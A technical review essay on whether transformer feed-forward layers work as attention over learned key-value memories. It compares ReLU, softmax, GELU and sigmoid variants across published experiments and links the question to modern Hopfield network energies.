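The small models are the best evidence that the replacement works, because they match in size and span method and score nearly the same. The large all-attention model did about as well as the large feed-forward model, with little more than half the parameters. That is impressive for the whole model, but it doesn't show that persistent vectors use parameters twice as efficiently as hidden units. A fair test would need a feed-forward model with 114 million parameters.

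On WikiText-103, where the model predicts whole words, the all-attention network had a perplexity of 20.6 with 133 million parameters. Transformer-XL, a transformer that reuses stored activations from earlier text, had a perplexity of 24.0 with 151 million. This 3.4-point gap is the largest in the paper but the least informative about feed-forward layers, because the all-attention network had adaptive span and Transformer-XL did not. A larger Transformer-XL, with 257 million parameters, reached 18.3.

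#### The ablations

Sukhbaatar and colleagues then changed the large model one feature at a time and tested the variants on text8.

| Variant | Difference from the all-attention layer |
|---|---|
| no persistent vectors | context slots only |
| attn-split | one softmax for the context slots and another for the persistent slots |
| head-split | half the heads use only context slots, the other half only persistent slots |
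| single-head | like attn-split, but with one set of persistent vectors of full width d per layer |
| FF-attn | ordinary blocks, with softmax in place of ReLU in the feed-forward layer |

Without persistent vectors, the model is a transformer with no feed-forward layers, and it performed poorly. This suggests that the feed-forward layers need a replacement, but this variant also has only 38 million parameters, a third as many as the full model, so part of the drop in performance may come from its size. 1,024 persistent vectors per head were enough for most of the benefit.

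The comparison with attn-split is the cleanest because both versions have the same slots and the same number of parameters, and differ only in the trade-off λ. All-attention did better, so it helps when a good match in one set of slots reduces the weight of the other.

Single-head did worse than attn-split, and comparing the two isolates the effect of dividing the persistent vectors among heads. A single set of 2,048 slots gives the layer 2,048 coefficients, each multiplying a value with 512 entries. Eight heads with 2,048 slots each give it 16,384 coefficients, each multiplying a value with 64 entries, with the same number of parameters. In this respect the all-attention layer resembles several small feed-forward layers side by side more than one large one.

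Head-split also did badly, but the reason is harder to identify because this variant changes two things at once. It leaves half the persistent vectors unused, which removes about a third of the parameters, and it stops half the heads from reading the context.

FF-attn tests the most direct reading of a feed-forward layer as attention. It keeps the layer in its usual place after self-attention and changes only the function that turns scores into coefficients, from ReLU to softmax. It did not match the all-attention layer, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues concluded that this change is not enough by itself. The comparison has two weaknesses. To compensate for the extra sublayer, they gave FF-attn 24 blocks instead of 36 and widened its feed-forward layers to 3,072 slots. These dimensions give about 101 million parameters in the attention and feed-forward matrices, against 113 million for the all-attention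 model, although they describe the sizes as equal. The variants also don't include an otherwise identical model with ReLU, so the ablation shows that the joint design beats a plain swap but doesn't measure how much the swap itself reduces performance.

### Persistent vectors as an addition

The next use of persistent vectors, in speech recognition, kept the feed-forward parts. In *DFSMN-SAN with Persistent Memory Model for Automatic Speech Recognition*, You, Su and colleagues (2019) started from a network with three self-attention layers and 30 feed-forward components that also filter neighboring sound frames. They trained it on 10,000 hours of Mandarin speech and then tried adding 64, 128 or 256 persistent slots to the self-attention layers.

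With 64 slots, the character error rate fell from 4.95% to 4.48% on the public AISHELL-2 recordings, and from 28.70% to 25.41% on spontaneous speech. The model grew only from 143 to 144 million parameters. With 256 slots, the error rates were almost the same, at 4.52% and 25.58%.

These gains came in a network that was already mostly feed-forward, so persistent vectors under a shared softmax do something the existing layers did not. Extra storage seems an unlikely explanation, since four times as many slots did not help. The persistent slots may instead help by changing how much weight the context receives, the same effect that separated all-attention from attn-split. You et al. did not test this.

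### TokenFormer gives up softmax

In a more radical proposal, *TokenFormer* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) replaces every matrix that multiplies the vector at a position with attention over learned vectors. This includes the matrices that make the queries, keys and values of self-attention. Self-attention between tokens keeps its softmax. The feed-forward layer becomes one set of n slots, and in the standard configuration n is four times the width of the stream.

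Attention over the learned vectors doesn't use softmax. If the scores of the n slots are s₁ to sₙ, the coefficient of slot i is

aᵢ = GELU(√n sᵢ / ‖s‖), where ‖s‖ = √(s₁² + … + sₙ²)

For the small layer with scores 2, 1 and −1, ‖s‖ is √6, so the scaled scores are 1.41, 0.71 and −0.71 and the coefficients are 1.30, 0.54 and −0.17. The coefficients don't sum to one, and one is negative. With the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is (1.13, 0.37).

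Dividing the scores by ‖s‖/√n is the same as applying RMSNorm to them without a trained gain. The replacement for the feed-forward layer is therefore

W₂ GELU(RMSNorm(W₁x))

with the keys as the rows of W₁ and the values as the columns of W₂. This is an ordinary feed-forward layer without biases, plus one normalization between the first matrix and the activation. One feature of softmax survives, because a larger score in one slot still shrinks the others. But Wang and colleagues, who say that they began by rewriting a two-layer network as attention, arrived at something very close to where they started.

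Wang and colleagues chose this function because softmax did worse. On the ImageNet image classification test, the model with softmax classified 79.6% of images correctly. Replacing the exponential with GELU raised this to 81.7%, and also changing the normalization raised it to 82.5%. A standard vision transformer with fewer parameters scored 82.3%, and a TokenFormer of the same size scored 82.1%. They attribute softmax's lower accuracy to its sharp coefficients, which leave very small gradients. Since the test changed attention over parameters throughout the network, it doesn't show how much of the 2.9-point gap came from the feed-forward layers.

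On text, TokenFormer did better than Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data for the same number of tokens. The version with 450 million parameters had a perplexity of 8.28, against 9.95 for Pythia with 410 million, and the 1.5-billion version had 6.91, against 7.51 for Pythia with 1.3 billion. The training recipe may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues took TokenFormer's recipe from Mamba, a language model without self-attention, and Mamba with 1.4 billion parameters did slightly better than TokenFormer, at 6.80.

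#### Adding slots to a trained model

TokenFormer was meant mainly to make models easier to enlarge. Wang and colleagues grew one from 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters in three stages. They kept the residual stream at 768 dimensions and the model at 12 layers, but increased each feed-forward block from 2,304 slots to 34,480. After training on 30 billion tokens at each stage, the largest model had a perplexity of 11.77. A transformer of the same size trained from scratch reached 11.63 with 300 billion tokens and 13.34 with 30 billion.

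With GELU, adding a slot whose key is all zeros leaves the model's output unchanged, as long as the factor √n keeps its old value, because the new slot's score is 0 for every input and GELU(0) = 0. With softmax, the same slot would add exp(0) = 1 to the denominator and reduce the weight of every existing slot.

An ordinary feed-forward layer already has this advantage. One can add hidden units without changing the width of the residual stream, and a new unit whose outgoing weights are zero leaves the output unchanged. TokenFormer makes the same kind of growth possible for the matrices around self-attention, which normally have no hidden units to add to.

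### A retest against gated layers

The 2017 and 2019 models were compared with ReLU layers, which most language models no longer use. In *Flash Multi-Head Feed-Forward Network*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the SwiGLU layers of a Llama-style model with multi-head attention over learned keys and values, keeping the number of parameters the same. They trained this "Parametric KV" model at two sizes, 128 and 370 million parameters, on 60 billion tokens each, and it did much worse than the SwiGLU model at both sizes.

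The same experiments included a design that borrows from attention but keeps SwiGLU. It splits the vector at each position into heads, typically of 128 dimensions, and gives each head several small SwiGLU layers. Each head then mixes its layers' outputs with positive weights that sum to one. This model had a lower loss than the standard one. So a model can perform well with several heads, and with normalized weights when each weight applies to a group of hundreds of slots. Zhang and colleagues regard Parametric KV as roughly the extreme case in which each group has a single slot.

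But splitting a layer into heads isn't enough. A simpler version, with one wide SwiGLU layer per head, lost its advantage beyond about 128 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its ratio of hidden units to input dimensions. The ratio is about 2.7 in a standard SwiGLU layer, but it was 16 in the simpler version at the smallest size and would be 45 at 1.3 billion parameters.

The failure of Parametric KV is the strongest evidence against using plain attention over parameters in a current model, but the test has limits. Replacing SwiGLU with attention both removes the gate and adds a normalization, so the test can't separate their effects. All models used the same optimizer settings, which may suit SwiGLU better. Parametric KV also keeps the learned vectors in a separate layer, like the 2017 design, so it doesn't test the joint softmax of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, which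 did better in their ablations.

### Why standard models keep the feed-forward layer

Designers have little reason to replace the feed-forward layer with attention over learned vectors. The early replacements offered equal quality at best, and the 2017 versions took a third longer to train. A replacement now also has to beat gated layers, which are a stronger baseline. TokenFormer's quality is competitive, but its replacement is nearly a feed-forward layer itself.

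Hardware and software also favor the established design. GPUs handle its large matrix multiplications well, and engineers continue to make the calculation faster. *Deep Kernel Fusion for Transformers* (2026), for example, combines all the steps of a SwiGLU layer in a single GPU program, which speeds up text generation by up to 13.2% on an H100. But similar optimization can make alternative layers competitive. Zhang and colleagues used such a program to run their multi-head layer up to 8% faster than a standard SwiGLU layer, with a third to a fifth of the peak memory.

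### From equal scores to equal function

The results of 2017 and 2019 show that a transformer can reach a given score without a ReLU layer, at least for small models trained from scratch. They don't show that the original layer was doing attention over stored vectors, because the score measures the whole network. None of these experiments replaced a trained feed-forward layer with attention while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The surrounding layers trained together with the replacement and could compensate for what it did badly. They probably did so to some extent, since softmax over fixed values can't match a ReLU layer on every input.

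Equal scores are even weaker evidence that the replacement does the same job if the feed-forward layer has spare capacity. *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* (Pires, Lopes and colleagues, 2023) found the feed-forward layers of translation models "highly redundant", despite their large share of the parameters. The 2017 replacement was also in a translation model. If much of the original layer was unnecessary there, the replacement could match its score by doing only part of its job.

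*Not all parameters are born equal* (2020) draws the stronger conclusion from an experiment that trained translation models with some of their weights frozen at random values. The paper compares embeddings, attention and feed-forward layers, and concludes that the last two are equally important and "fulfil the same functionality". It is reasonable to infer equal importance from such a test, but not equal function, because parts that do different jobs can be equally necessary, like a car's engine and wheels.

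Average scores are also too coarse to show whether two models can recall the same facts. Suppose one character in a thousand depends on a fact, such as which country has Paris as its capital, and one model gives the right character a probability of 0.5 while another gives it 0.05. The second model's loss on that character is higher by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Averaged over a thousand characters, the difference is 0.0033 bits per character, too small to show reliably in scores with two decimal places. Two models that both score 1.11 on text8 could therefore differ greatly in what they can recall.

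Replacing ReLU with softmax brought at most a tiny gain in 2017, and softmax did worse in the comparisons on ImageNet and with SwiGLU. If the feed-forward layer only looked up stored items, one might expect softmax to win easily. Zhong and colleagues calculated how much the other stored items disturb a lookup when all keys and values are random and the query equals one of the keys. With ReLU, the ratio of noise to signal, measured by squared length, is about m/(2d) for a layer with m slots and d dimensions, which is 2 for 2,048 slots and 512 dimensions. With the exponential that attention uses, the noise for the same layer is practically zero. Since softmax didn't win easily in the experiments, either the learned keys and inputs are far from random, or the layer also computes things that a sharper lookup doesn't improve.

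## What changes when softmax replaces ReLU?

Replacing ReLU with softmax changes a feed-forward layer in two ways. An exponential replaces ReLU, and the layer then divides each coefficient by the sum of all the coefficients. We can make either change without the other, which gives four versions of the small layer used earlier. Its keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), its values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the input (2, 1) gives scores of 2, 1 and −1. The table shows each version's output for this input, for the doubled input, and for the original input after we add a fourth slot with key (1, 1) and value (0, −1).

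| Coefficients | x = (2, 1) | x = (4, 2) | x = (2, 1), fourth slot added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | (2, −2) |
| ReLU, divided by the total | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, −0.33) |
| exp | (7.76, 3.09) | (54.73, 7.52) | (7.76, −17.00) |
| exp, divided by the total (softmax) | (0.74, 0.29) | (0.88, 0.12) | (0.25, −0.56) |

### The size of the input

Dividing by the total stops the ReLU output from growing with x, so normalized ReLU gives the same output for both inputs. The exponential changes the proportions between the coefficients. The first coefficient is 2.7 times the second for the original input and 7.4 times for the doubled one. The size of the input to a softmax layer therefore controls how much of the weight goes to the best-matching slot. As x grows, the output approaches that slot's value, (1, 0). As x shrinks toward zero, the output approaches the average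 of the three values, (0.67, 0.67), while the unnormalized ReLU output approaches zero.

A real transformer seldom doubles the feed-forward input x, because pre-norm first projects each vector onto a sphere, as *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) describes. The trained gain can stretch that sphere, but the inputs still have bounded length, so a ReLU layer's output on them is bounded too. This somewhat weakens the earlier argument that no softmax over fixed values can match a ReLU layer everywhere.

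Scale still matters because training can lengthen the keys, and doubling every key has the same effect on the scores as doubling x. It also matters because the direction of x varies from token to token. A ReLU layer adds a large vector to the residual stream when x matches several keys well and a small one when it matches few, whereas a softmax layer's output is never longer than its longest value vector.

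### Competition between slots

Adding a fourth slot with a score of 3 leaves the other ReLU coefficients at 2, 1 and 0. With softmax, the other coefficients fall by about two thirds, from 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 to 0.242, 0.089 and 0.012. The new slot's value, (0, −1), adds nothing to the first coordinate of the output, but with softmax that coordinate still drops from 0.74 to 0.25 because the other coefficients are smaller.

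The other two rows show that the division alone makes the slots compete. The exponential without division leaves the first coordinate at 7.76, while ReLU with division cuts it in half. In a ReLU layer, what one slot adds to the stream depends only on the input, the slot's key and its value, whereas in a softmax layer it also depends on the scores of all the other slots.

A weaker form of competition returns at the next layer, which takes a normalized copy of the residual stream as input. A very large contribution from one slot reduces the relative size of everything else in that copy.

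### When no key matches

The input (−1, −2) has negative scores with all three keys: −1, −2 and −1. The ReLU layer outputs (0, 0) and leaves the residual stream unchanged. Softmax weights always sum to one, and the softmax layer outputs (0.84, 0.58). This vector is longer than the softmax layer's output for (2, 1), an input that matches two of the keys.

A softmax layer can still output close to zero when nothing matches if it reserves one slot with a value of zero and gives that slot a high score. Attention heads in language models often do something similar with the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models need a sink for one simple task. When a trigger token appears, the head must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors, and at every other position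 it must output zero. The head can't set the values of ordinary tokens to zero, because it needs them at the trigger. Away from the trigger, its weight must therefore go elsewhere, and in a single-layer model nearly all of it must go to the first token. In a model with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has such a sink at some position.

Ran-Milo also constructs a ReLU head that solves the task exactly while giving the first token no weight. In experiments on the same task, softmax models developed strong sinks and ReLU models did not. The task is artificial, but it resembles the behavior of a known head in the language model Gemma 7B, which responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

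GELU coefficients can also be negative, though no lower than about −0.17. For (−1, −2), the output is (−0.32, −0.20). So a GELU slot can add its value for one input and subtract a little of it for another, while a softmax slot can only add its value in varying amounts.

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) found that models use these small negative numbers, so they are more than a side effect of choosing a smooth function. Removing only the negative inputs to the activation function in a small group of units harmed the models' predictions and grammar far more than doing the same in randomly chosen units. Gerstner and Schütze point out that coefficients in gated layers can be strongly negative, which makes a slot's coefficient even less like an attention weight.

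### What the length of a key or value means

Researchers who treat slots as memories often inspect the keys and values. What they can learn from these vectors depends on which changes to the weights leave the layer's output the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists these changes, called symmetries, for both ReLU and softmax.

The ReLU rescaling symmetry multiplies a slot's key by some a > 0 and divides its value by a. With a = 2, the first slot of the small layer gets the key (2, 0) and the value (½, 0). The ReLU output for the input (2, 1) is still (2, 1), but the softmax output changes from (0.74, 0.29) to (0.48, 0.05).

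With softmax, adding the same vector c to every key leaves the output unchanged, because every score changes by the same amount, x · c, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding (1, 0) to the three keys changes the scores to 4, 3 and 1. The softmax output stays the same, but the ReLU output changes from (2, 1) to (5, 4).

The length of a ReLU key therefore has no meaning by itself, and neither does the length of its value. Ranking slots by value length to find those with the largest effect could give any order, even for layers that compute the same function. The directions of both vectors and the product of their lengths do not depend on the choice of a, so they are safer to interpret.

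Softmax coefficients depend only on the differences between keys, so even the direction of a single key is arbitrary. If we subtract the first key from all three, it becomes (0, 0) and its score is zero for every input, but its slot still gets a coefficient of 0.705 for x = (2, 1). Which inputs a softmax slot responds to therefore depends on the other slots, whereas the sign of a ReLU slot's own score determines whether it is active. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) uses the same symmetry to simplify ordinary attention heads. A bias that a head adds to all its keys cancels in the softmax, so it doesn't affect the head's output.

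If a softmax layer has an output bias, its values can similarly all be shifted by the same vector without changing the layer's output. The coefficients sum to one, so adding a vector w to every value adds w to the output, and subtracting w from the bias cancels the change.

Training may determine some of these choices. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favors keys and values of equal length. A key of length 10 with a value of length 0.1 gives a penalty of 100.01, while lengths of 1 and 1 give the same function with a penalty of 2. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) lists equal lengths as the balanced state of a ReLU neuron. In a layer that reached this state, either length would measure the strength of the slot.

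Few current models use ReLU. GELU has no exact rescaling symmetry, because doubling a score of 1 raises the coefficient from 0.84 to 1.95 rather than 1.68. In a gated layer, the coefficient is f(x · gᵢ)(x · kᵢ), so multiplying kᵢ by any nonzero number and dividing vᵢ by the same number leaves the output unchanged. That number can be negative, so the sign of a gated slot's value is uninformative without kᵢ. A value that seems to promote "France" may suppress it on the inputs where the slot is active.

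### Softmax in a trained translation model

Replacing ReLU with softmax also changes how well a network trains. In *A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2023) made this replacement in the feed-forward layers of a small translation model, changing nothing else. They trained the model, which had 512 dimensions and 1,024 slots per layer, on IWSLT14, a set of 153,000 German-English sentence pairs. They also tried softmax followed by layer normalization of the layer's output.

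| Feed-forward layer | BLEU | Variance of output ÷ variance of residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 34.22 | 0.27 |
| softmax | 33.08 | 0.01 |
| softmax, then layer normalization | 34.21 | 0.34 |

Plain softmax lowered the BLEU score by 1.14 points. Judging by the last column, this was because the softmax layer's output was so small next to the residual stream that it hardly changed the sum. This is partly a failure of training, since the formula allows value vectors about five times as long, which would have restored the original ratio. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the learned vectors by √512 from the start in their 2017 attempt, which roughly matched its baseline. The model of Shen and colleagues also matched ReLU when layer normalization was added to enlarge the output.

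Shen and colleagues conclude from the third row that a feed-forward layer and a key-value memory with softmax are "equivalent" once the memory has layer normalization. The evidence supports only the claim that the two reach the same score on one small task. The two still compute different functions. When no key matches, a ReLU layer outputs zero, but layer normalization rescales even a small softmax output to a standard size.

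Their next experiment, which varied the number of slots from 32 to 4,096, also counts against equivalence. ReLU beat plain softmax at every size, and at 3,072 and 4,096 slots it also beat softmax with layer normalization.

#### The denominator cancels

Shen and colleagues attribute the poor results with many slots to competition among the slots. They found that the top 0.2% of softmax slots, about six in a layer of 3,072, held over 85% of the weight, and the concentration grew with the number of slots. The other slots then get little gradient to learn from, and their values became more alike. ReLU spread its weight over more slots, although it too is selective. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers*, counted an average of fewer than 200 active slots out of 2,053 in every layer of a ReLU language model.

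But competition through the softmax denominator can't be the whole explanation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, observed that layer normalization cancels a softmax denominator. Dividing all the coefficients by their total only rescales the output, and layer normalization removes that scale. The exponential and softmax versions of the small layer therefore give identical results when layer normalization follows.

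The same algebra applies to the model in the third row of the table. Deleting its softmax denominator would leave its outputs and gradients unchanged, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. The model is therefore equivalent to a feed-forward layer with an exponential activation, followed by layer normalization, and its deficit at 3,072 slots must come from the exponential or the layer normalization. The measure of concentration suggests that the exponential is responsible, since Shen and colleagues also divided the ReLU coefficients by their total before comparing them with the softmax coefficients.

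*Softmax Linear Units* tested a related design in much larger models, with up to 50 billion parameters. Its coefficient for slot i is the score sᵢ multiplied by softmax(s)ᵢ, so strong slots suppress weak ones. The design was meant to make hidden units easier to interpret. On its own, the function made a language model perform like one 30–50% smaller. With an extra layer normalization after it, the models matched ordinary ones to within about 5% in effective model size. However, the normalization may have reduced the gain in interpretability by restoring small activations that the function had suppressed.

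Even there, models with the same average loss did not get the same results on every task. The ordinary models seemed better at TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, and the modified ones at arithmetic. The differences followed no systematic pattern across tasks, so they are only a hint that the choice of activation affects stored facts.

Csordás and colleagues compared softmax and ReLU in a product-key memory, a layer designed explicitly as a memory. It has many slots, and it reduces the computation needed to search them by building each key from two half-keys and using only the best matches. The original version used softmax, by analogy with attention. Switching to ReLU lowered the perplexity of a small language model from 13.96 to 12.77, though an ordinary feed-forward layer with as many parameters did better still, at 11.81. In Wang and colleagues' ImageNet tests, too, most of the gain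 over softmax came from replacing the exponential while keeping a normalization. For fixed slots, softmax's exponential seems to be at least as much of a problem as its normalization.

### ReLU and sigmoid in self-attention

Even if ReLU works better than softmax over fixed slots, it may not work better over context slots. When Shen and colleagues tried it in self-attention, the model didn't converge. The main reason is that the number of slots varies. A feed-forward layer has the same m slots for every input, so the values can absorb any constant factor during training. A self-attention head has one slot for each token it can see, and no single constant suits both a text of ten tokens and one of ten thousand.

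If the scores and the entries of the values are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the output of a ReLU head with n slots has variance n/2. Any part the values share grows faster, because the head multiplies it by the sum of the coefficients. With these scores, the average ReLU coefficient is about 0.4, so the sum is about 40 for 100 tokens and 4,000 for 10,000 tokens. In Ran-Milo's example, repeating a text doubles the output of a ReLU head at the final position, although the average of the token vectors stays the same.

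Softmax avoids this growth, but it spreads its weight more thinly as the number of keys increases, a problem that *softmax is not enough (for sharp out-of-distribution)* analyzes. If one key has a score of 5 and all the others have a score of 0, the matching key gets a coefficient of 0.94 among 10 keys, 0.13 among 1,000 and 0.0015 among 100,000. A head that picks out one token in short texts can therefore average over everything in long ones. ReLU gives the keys with a score of 0 no weight at any length, so dividing its output by n makes it smaller but doesn't mix in other values.

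#### Correcting for length

Most of the successful alternatives to softmax restore some correction for length. Shen and colleagues divided the ReLU coefficients by a multiple of √(n/2). The model then converged, but its 33.19 BLEU was about a point behind softmax. It reached 34.56 only after they added training penalties, one of which pushed each query's coefficients toward a sum of one. This model beat softmax on long documents, with 32.89 against 31.74 BLEU at 1,024 tokens, and did about as well at 128 tokens. Because its training encouraged approximate normalization, the result does not show that ReLU attention can succeed without any normalization.

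In *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers*, Wortsman, Lee and colleagues (2023) divided the ReLU coefficients by the sequence length n. This keeps them similar in size to softmax coefficients, which average exactly 1/n. They tested several powers of n and several activation functions on image classification. Results were usually best with a power close to 1, where no activation function was clearly better than the others and ReLU approached or matched softmax. In this setting, correcting for length mattered more than the choice of nonlinearity.

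The largest direct comparison uses the sigmoid. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, compute each coefficient as σ(s − log n), which equals exp(s)/(exp(s) + n). Each token's coefficient depends only on its own score and the length of the text. With n = 4,096, a score of 0 gives a coefficient of about 1/4,096, and a token needs a score of 8.3 to get a coefficient of one half. They trained language models both ways and averaged the results on nine benchmarks:

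| Parameters | Length in tokens | Extra normalization of the head output | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,048 | no | 49.4 | 49.5 |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | no | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | yes | 49.4 | 50.2 |
| 7 billion | 4,096 | yes | 59.0 | 59.6 |

Sigmoid attention matched softmax at the shorter sequence length. It did worse at the longer one because training was slightly unstable, but an extra normalization layer fixed this. So the coefficients do not need a shared denominator, at least up to 7 billion parameters. The size of the output still had to be controlled, especially as the number of slots grew. ReLU was less reliable than the sigmoid in the same study, working well on images but proving unstable and less accurate in speech recognition.

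Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly agrees that attention needs some normalization, but that its weights need not sum to one. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) replaced the softmax denominator with a vector norm in Llama-style language models, and the loss followed that of ordinary softmax precisely. A learned gate in the same place did slightly worse. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the success of softmax to the combination of positive coefficients and division by their total, and reports that the function that makes the coefficients positive need not be the exponential.

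Lu and Yang's (2026) attention layers divide the scores by their overall length and then apply ReLU. The division changes the coefficients' sizes but not which of them are zero, so a high score in one slot cannot reduce another slot's coefficient to zero. The layers' advantage over softmax attention may not come from ReLU alone, because they also learn to mix information across positions.

*Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) uses sigmoid attention in models of gene activity in single cells. It argues that independent coefficients describe gene regulation more realistically than softmax's competing ones, because one gene's influence need not shrink when another gene also has an influence.

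## What do modern Hopfield networks add to this reading?

The slot sum gives a feed-forward layer the form of a memory, but it doesn't define when the layer has recalled an item or how many items it can hold. Hopfield networks, a family of associative memories from physics, have precise definitions of recall and capacity. They also give the activation function a meaning. It is the slope of a memory's energy function, and the layer performs one update of that memory.

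The convergence and capacity theorems for modern Hopfield networks require, beyond the slot sum, that the values be proportional to the keys and that the network repeat its update until it settles. A transformer trains its values without the first constraint and applies each layer only once. In 2026 measurements of several trained models, most values pointed against their keys, whereas a Hopfield memory requires them to point in the same direction.

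### Recall as descent on an energy

In John Hopfield's 1982 network, each of N units has the state +1 or −1, and a memory is a pattern ξ of N such signs. The coupling between two units is positive if they have the same sign in most of the stored patterns, and negative if they usually differ. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy and updates one unit at a time. It multiplies the states of the other units by their couplings to that unit, adds the products, and gives the unit the sign of the sum.

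An energy measures how well the state σ of all the units matches the stored patterns. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, it is

E(σ) = −Σᵢ (ξᵢ · σ)²

The dot product is N for a perfect match and typically about √N in size for an unrelated random pattern, so stored patterns tend to have low energy. Dehghani (2026) shows in *Memory as an Energy Landscape* that every flip lowers the energy. The network has a finite number of states, so it must eventually stop. In one simulation with 400 units and 18 random patterns, Dehghani flipped 28% of the signs in a stored pattern, and the network recovered it exactly.

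The proof requires symmetric couplings, meaning that any two units influence each other equally strongly. Without symmetry, there is generally no energy function. The units must also update one at a time, because a network that updates them simultaneously can alternate forever between two states. Even then, the network may settle in a state that isn't one of the stored patterns. For example, a majority vote over three stored patterns can be a stable state, even though it matches each of them at only three quarters of the units.

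Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, replaced the square with a general interaction function F:

E(σ) = −Σᵢ F(ξᵢ · σ)

With F(z) = z², this is Hopfield's 1982 network. Higher powers give strong matches more weight relative to weak ones. In a network of 100 units, a perfect match has a dot product of 100 and a typical chance match has one of about 10. With the square, one perfect match counts as much as 100 chance matches, and with the fourth power it counts as much as 10,000. Networks with these sharper energy functions are called modern Hopfield networks or dense associative memories.

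### The activation function is the slope of the energy

To turn this memory into a feed-forward network, we split each stored pattern into an input part kᵢ and an output part vᵢ. The input units stay fixed at x, and the memory fills in the output units y. The energy is

E(x, y) = −Σᵢ F(kᵢ · x + vᵢ · y)

Krotov and Hopfield start every output unit at a tiny value, −ε, and update it once by comparing the energies of its two possible signs. For small ε, the difference between those energies is 2ε times the sum of F′(kᵢ · x) multiplied by the pattern's entry for that unit. Dividing by 2ε leaves the slot sum:

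Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x)vᵢ, with f = F′

The same result follows from calculus, since the slot sum is the negative gradient of E with respect to y at y = 0. Any feed-forward layer without biases is therefore one gradient descent step, with step size 1, on such an energy. The keys and values can differ freely because they are two parts of one longer pattern. A second step would start from a nonzero y, which would change the scores, but a transformer layer takes only one step.

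| Activation f(z) | Interaction function F(z) | Growth of F for large z |
|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | log(1 + exp(z)) | z |
| z (no activation function) | z²/2 | z² |
| ReLU(z) | ReLU(z)²/2 | z² |
| ReLU(z)² | ReLU(z)³/3 | z³ |
| exp(z) | exp(z) | exponential |

ReLU therefore corresponds to n = 2, where n is the power at which F grows. Krotov and Hopfield argue that the memory's behavior depends mainly on this growth. If so, GELU belongs in the same class as ReLU.

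The exclusive-or function shows that the rectification matters even when n stays the same. Krotov and Hopfield store the four rows of its truth table, with −1 for false and +1 for true, as patterns of two inputs and one output: (−1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). For the inputs 1 and −1, an output of 1 gives dot products of −1, −1, 3 and −1 with the four patterns. An output of −1 gives 1, −3, 1 and 1. The squares add up to 12 in both cases, so the two outputs have the same energy in the 1982 memory. If F is zero for negative dot products, the sums are 9 and 3, and the correct output, 1, has the lower energy.

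In the feed-forward form of the same memory, the four scores are 0, −2, 2 and 0, so only the third slot is active, and its value is the answer. This is the XOR lookup table shown earlier as a feed-forward layer with one hidden unit per input.

#### From features to prototypes

Krotov and Hopfield tested different powers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Their network had 784 input units for the pixels, 10 output units for the digits and 2,000 memories, which they trained by gradient descent. With n = 2, the error on test images was about 1.6%, in line with the best published results for comparable networks. With n = 3, every run they plotted had a lower error than that. Training was also somewhat faster with n = 3, where the test error first fell below 2% after 158 to 262 passes through the data, compared with 179 to 312 for n = 2.

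More importantly, the content of the memories changed with n. With n = 2 or 3, individual memories didn't look like digits, and most supported three to five different digits. With n = 30, most looked like whole digits or large parts of them, and over 40% supported a single digit. For more than 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, no other memory then contributed even 90% as much as the largest contributor. Krotov and Hopfield describe this as a change from matching features to matching prototypes.

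Accuracy remained competitive even around n = 20, although the networks were by then computing in a very different way. The theory supports the memory reading less than its name suggests, because it places ReLU at the feature end of the scale, where one answer comes from many slots and one slot contributes to several answers. However, the evidence comes from a small image classifier, and a language model's keys could become more selective during training than this network's were.

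### Softmax from a logarithmic energy

The memories so far have binary states, while a transformer works with real numbers. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, therefore defined an energy for a continuous state x. Without its constants, it is

E(x) = ½ x · x − (1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β ξᵢ · x)

The quadratic term keeps the state from growing without limit, and β controls how sharply the memory separates patterns. The gradient is

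∇E(x) = x − Σᵢ aᵢξᵢ, with a = softmax(β ξ₁ · x, β ξ₂ · x, …)

Setting the gradient to zero suggests the update x_new = Σᵢ aᵢξᵢ, which replaces the state with a softmax average of the stored patterns. This update never raises the energy. The logarithmic term, including its minus sign, is concave, so it never rises above its tangents. Replacing it with its tangent at the current state gives a quadratic function that equals the energy there and is nowhere below it. The softmax average minimizes this quadratic, so the energy at the new state is no higher than at the current one.

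For example, suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the starting state is (0.6, 0.4). With β = 8, one update gives (0.83, 0.17) and the second gives (0.995, 0.005), so the memory retrieves the nearer pattern. With β = 1, the first update gives (0.55, 0.45), and further updates approach the average, (0.5, 0.5). Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update is typically enough when a pattern is well separated from the others. The error shrinks in proportion to exp(−βΔ), where the separation Δ is the pattern's dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with another pattern. Patterns that are close together share a stable state near their average.

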